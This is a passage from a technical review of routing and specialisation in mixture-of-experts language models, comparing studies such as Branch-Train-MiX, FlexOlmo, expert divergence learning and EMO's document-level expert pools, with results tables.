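Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, use data closer to language. Each task consists of a table of facts, such as Paris–France and Madrid–Spain, and sentence templates for stating them, such as "… is in …". The paper proves that a one-layer MoE transformer can have a separate expert for each task. One attention head represents the template, another the subject, and the router uses only the template. Each expert's size depends only on its own task's templates and facts.

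The proof sets the weights by hand, so it does not show that training would find them. It also has a gap when templates for different tasks begin the same way. In the paper's example, "Paris is in France" and "English is spoken widely in Canada" belong to different tasks, but both have "is" after the subject. At that word, a router that ignores the subject cannot yet tell the tasks apart.

To see what training does, Nandakumar and colleagues trained small one-layer models on facts from Wikidata with three objectives: the prediction loss alone, the prediction loss with a balancing loss, and the prediction loss with a task-routing loss. The last assigns each task to an expert and penalizes the router by

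−(1/N) Σ log p(assigned expert)

averaged over N tokens. With the first two objectives, the router spread each task over several experts. With the task-routing loss, most of a task's tokens went to one expert. The table shows accuracy with 20 tasks.

| Experts | Prediction loss alone | With balancing | With task routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.6% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
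| 5 | 88.7% | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| 7 | 89.6% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| 9 | 86.9% | 87.5% | 90.7% |

Across 10 to 40 tasks, training with the task-routing loss gave better results than training with the prediction loss alone in 14 of the 16 settings with more than one expert. Clear routes therefore did not reduce accuracy here, but they did not emerge without the task-routing loss. A single expert did nearly as well, so these tasks gave little reason to divide the work. The experiments also did not test whether removing an expert would reduce accuracy only on its own tasks.

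### Routing whole passages

A router that chooses experts once per passage cannot send individual words in that passage to different experts. *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) compares this approach with ordinary token routing in small models with four experts per layer. The table shows perplexity with two experts active.

| Routing | Wikipedia in four languages | English web text |
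|---|---|---|
| Each token, in every layer | 9.91 | 22.63 |
| Whole sequence, in every layer | 10.67 | 24.98 |
| Whole sequence, once for all layers | 11.61 | 25.69 |
| Dense model with the same active parameters | 10.83 | 24.39 |

Routing whole sequences lost most of the benefit of having experts, and on web text it did worse than the dense model. But Fan and colleagues found that it produced weak specialization by topic when they ran the models on six groups of MMLU questions. Token routing produced very different patterns. The sequence router did not separate languages, even after training on four of them.

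They also assigned one expert to each language by hand. The resulting model had a perplexity of 11.72, about the same as the 11.61 of a learned router that chose experts once for all layers. They concluded that the model needs more possible routes, which a separate choice in each layer provides. But the comparison may understate the value of dividing by language, because the learned router ran two experts per sequence. If the hand-assigned model ran only one, it is fairer to compare it with a learned router limited to one expert, which had a perplexity of 13.63, much worse than 11.72.

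In their test of frozen routers, a router that kept its random initial weights throughout training did about as well as a learned one, with a perplexity of 9.81 against 9.91 for token routing and 10.60 against 10.67 for sequence routing. Choosing new random router weights at every step raised perplexity to about 11.7 for both kinds of routing. The experts evidently needed a stable division, but the router did not have to learn it. The frozen division was not entirely arbitrary, because the rest of the network could learn hidden states that suited it.

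### Experts trained on separate data

Developers can also train experts separately and join them afterwards. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained three copies of the dense model Llama-2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They combined the FFNs of these copies and the original model into MoE layers with four experts, averaged all the other weights, and trained the result on 80 billion more tokens of mixed text.

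Training the copies on separate data did not entirely separate their abilities. The mathematics copy improved from 14.7 to 39.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but also from 12.8 to 25.0 on the programming test HumanEval. Its score on general trivia fell from 58.5 to 37.1.

With a balancing loss, the routers of the merged model followed the original domains only in part. Knowledge questions went mostly to the Wikipedia expert and programming tasks to the code expert, but GSM8K problems went mainly to the code expert and the original general expert. Problems from a harder mathematics test went to the mathematics expert more often. Without the balancing loss, the mathematics expert dominated in every domain and the code expert was almost unused. In a shorter run of 10 billion tokens, balancing raised the HumanEval score from 19.5 to 27.4 and lowered the GSM8K score from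 34.6 to 29.8.

The merged model averaged 47.9 across the tests, compared with 46.3 for a model upcycled from identical copies on the same data and 47.3 for one upcycled with similar computing time. Separate training therefore helped modestly. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also built experts that each contained a quarter of every domain's FFN, and the average score on a smaller set of tests fell from 34.7 to 22.2. That drop overstates the value of keeping domains apart, because cutting up a trained FFN lowers the score by itself. The score was 28.0 when they cut each FFN in half without mixing domains and ran two of the eight halves. They did not test the merged model with an expert removed.

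*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) makes the ability to remove experts central to its design. Each data owner adds one expert to a public model whose weights stay fixed. The owner trains only the new expert and its row of the router matrix, using private text and keeping the public expert alongside. The row starts as the average embedding of sample documents, so it points toward text of that kind. The developers combine the experts by stacking the experts' rows into one router, and they can remove an expert by deleting its row.

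The combined model has experts for seven kinds of text, including news, code and academic papers, and improved on the public model by an average of 41 percent across 31 tests. It also beat an ordinary MoE model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation. The largest version uses 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters at a time, so it saves less computation than most current MoE models.

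Deleting an expert removes what its dataset contributed, because that dataset changed no other weights. An optional last step weakens this guarantee slightly, since it adjusts all the router rows together on public text chosen to resemble the private data. The guarantee covers only the dataset's contribution, so a model without its code expert keeps whatever the public model and the other experts learned about programming from their own text.

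### Rewarding different routes for different domains

A milder approach trains all the experts together and adds a loss that encourages different routing for different domains. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages the router's probabilities over each domain in a batch and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between every pair of domains. The added loss is the average of −log(JSD) over these pairs, and a pair's term is large when the two domains use the experts similarly.

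They justify the method by splitting the variety in routing into two parts. Let p̄ be the average routing distribution over the batch, p̄_D the average over domain D, p the distribution for one token, and H the entropy. Then

H(p̄) − avg H(p) = [H(p̄) − avg H(p̄_D)] + [avg H(p̄_D) − avg H(p)]

The first bracket is the variety between domains, and the second is the variety within them. Suppose a batch is half code and half prose, and the router sends each token to one of two experts with certainty.

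| Code to experts 1 and 2 | Prose to experts 1 and 2 | Between domains | Within domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 75%, 25% | 25%, 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The load over the whole batch is even in all three cases, so a balancing loss computed over the batch does not distinguish them, but the new loss favours the third case.

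Li and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text. They labelled the text either by these three sources or by 49 finer categories, mostly topics within each language. The added loss improved language prediction and slowed training of the largest model by only about 2 percent. That 15-billion-parameter model's average score on seven tests was 35.59 without the loss, 36.34 with three labels and 36.65 with 49. Half of the last gain came from a single science exam.

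With the finer labels, the largest model's routes for English, Chinese and mathematics overlapped less, most clearly in layer 4. These three kinds of text differ greatly in vocabulary, so the router could separate them largely by token ID. Li and colleagues also shuffled the rows of one layer's router at a time, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. In most layers, this raised perplexity more for the models trained with the new loss, so their experts were less interchangeable. But shuffling would also harm a model whose experts specialized in commas and verbs rather than domains. Li and colleagues did not test the models with a domain's experts removed, or with only those experts active.

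### One pool of experts per document

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that experts can work in separable groups. Its model, also called EMO, needs no domain labels. During training, the model averages the router's probabilities over all tokens in a document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages as that document's pool. Each token then selects its experts from the pool.

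Suppose a document has three tokens, the pool size is two, and each token uses one expert.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 3. The second token would have gone to expert 4 but now goes to expert 3, with a rescaled weight of 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. Common words such as "the" must also go to experts in the pool, so the same word can go to different experts in a medical article and a film review. The average includes later tokens, so routing in training depends slightly on words that would not yet be available when the model generates text.

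Balancing load within small batches would spread each document's tokens across the experts again, so Wang and colleagues balance over many documents. They also vary the pool size at random. In a shorter run, a model trained only with pools of 32 scored 36.6 on MMLU when using 32 experts but 33.6 when using all its experts, so its groups did not combine well. With random pool sizes, the full model scored 38.1.

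The main model has 128 experts per layer, including one shared expert, and was trained on a trillion tokens. Used in full, it did slightly worse than an ordinary but otherwise identical MoE on four of five test groups, for example scoring 57.9 against 59.7 on question answering and similar generation tasks. It scored slightly higher on MMLU, 42.8 against 42.4.

The two models differed much more when Wang and colleagues kept only the experts that the router favoured for each subject. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 point and the ordinary model lost more than 10. With an eighth, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. A better method of choosing experts did not prevent the ordinary model's poor performance when few were kept. Random groups of EMO's experts soon did no better than guessing.

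EMO also separated domains more than the ordinary model did. Across 24 categories of web text, the cosine similarity between two domains' average routing was mostly above 0.6 in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. When Wang and colleagues clustered tokens by their routes, the ordinary model's clusters included prepositions and proper names, while EMO's included health, politics and reviews. EMO's training forces the tokens of one document to share a pool of experts, but it does not force separate documents on health to share one, so the training rule did not impose that part of the pattern.

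An ordinary model can also acquire much of this structure late in training. Wang and colleagues took a model that had trained on a trillion tokens and applied the document pools only during the final 50 billion. The table shows MMLU scores for both versions.

| Experts kept | Pools throughout training | Pools only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
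| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With 32 experts, a 10-point drop would leave the ordinary model at about 32 points, so the late change in training recovered roughly two thirds of the gap. As in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, changing training late altered established routes.

### Why a cheap division may not arise by itself

Expert divergence learning lowered the prediction loss, and EMO's document pools did little harm to results on most tests, so domain modules are probably not a poor way to predict text. A likely explanation is that many divisions predict text about equally well, so minimizing the prediction loss does little to steer training toward the one people would find useful. Fan and colleagues' results with frozen routers fit this explanation. Which division a model learns could then depend on its initial weights, the scope of load balancing and early routing choices.

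The lack of domain modules in an ordinary MoE model would therefore not show that language is hard to divide by domain, and a division by word type would not show that word types are the natural units of the task.

How much a scheme hurts performance depends on how much freedom it leaves the router. Choosing experts once per sequence caused a large loss. EMO caused only a small one, and it lets each token choose within its pool and gives every token a shared expert. Similarly, in the eight-language testbed of Falke and colleagues, the best division followed language for only about half of the tokens. EMO activates only about a billion parameters at a time, and it is unknown whether its loss would stay small in a much larger model.

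Even if a set of experts can work without the others, removing it may not remove its knowledge from the model. Wang and colleagues suggest disabling the groups associated with gambling or adult content in products for children, and restricting access to biomedical knowledge, but they did not test this. Their method trains each pool to handle its own documents, but does not prevent other experts from learning the same material. It may even encourage duplication, because every pool has to handle grammar and common facts mostly on its own. Disabling each of two pools in turn would show whether the model loses mainly that pool's domain, and disabling an equally busy group of other experts would serve as a control.
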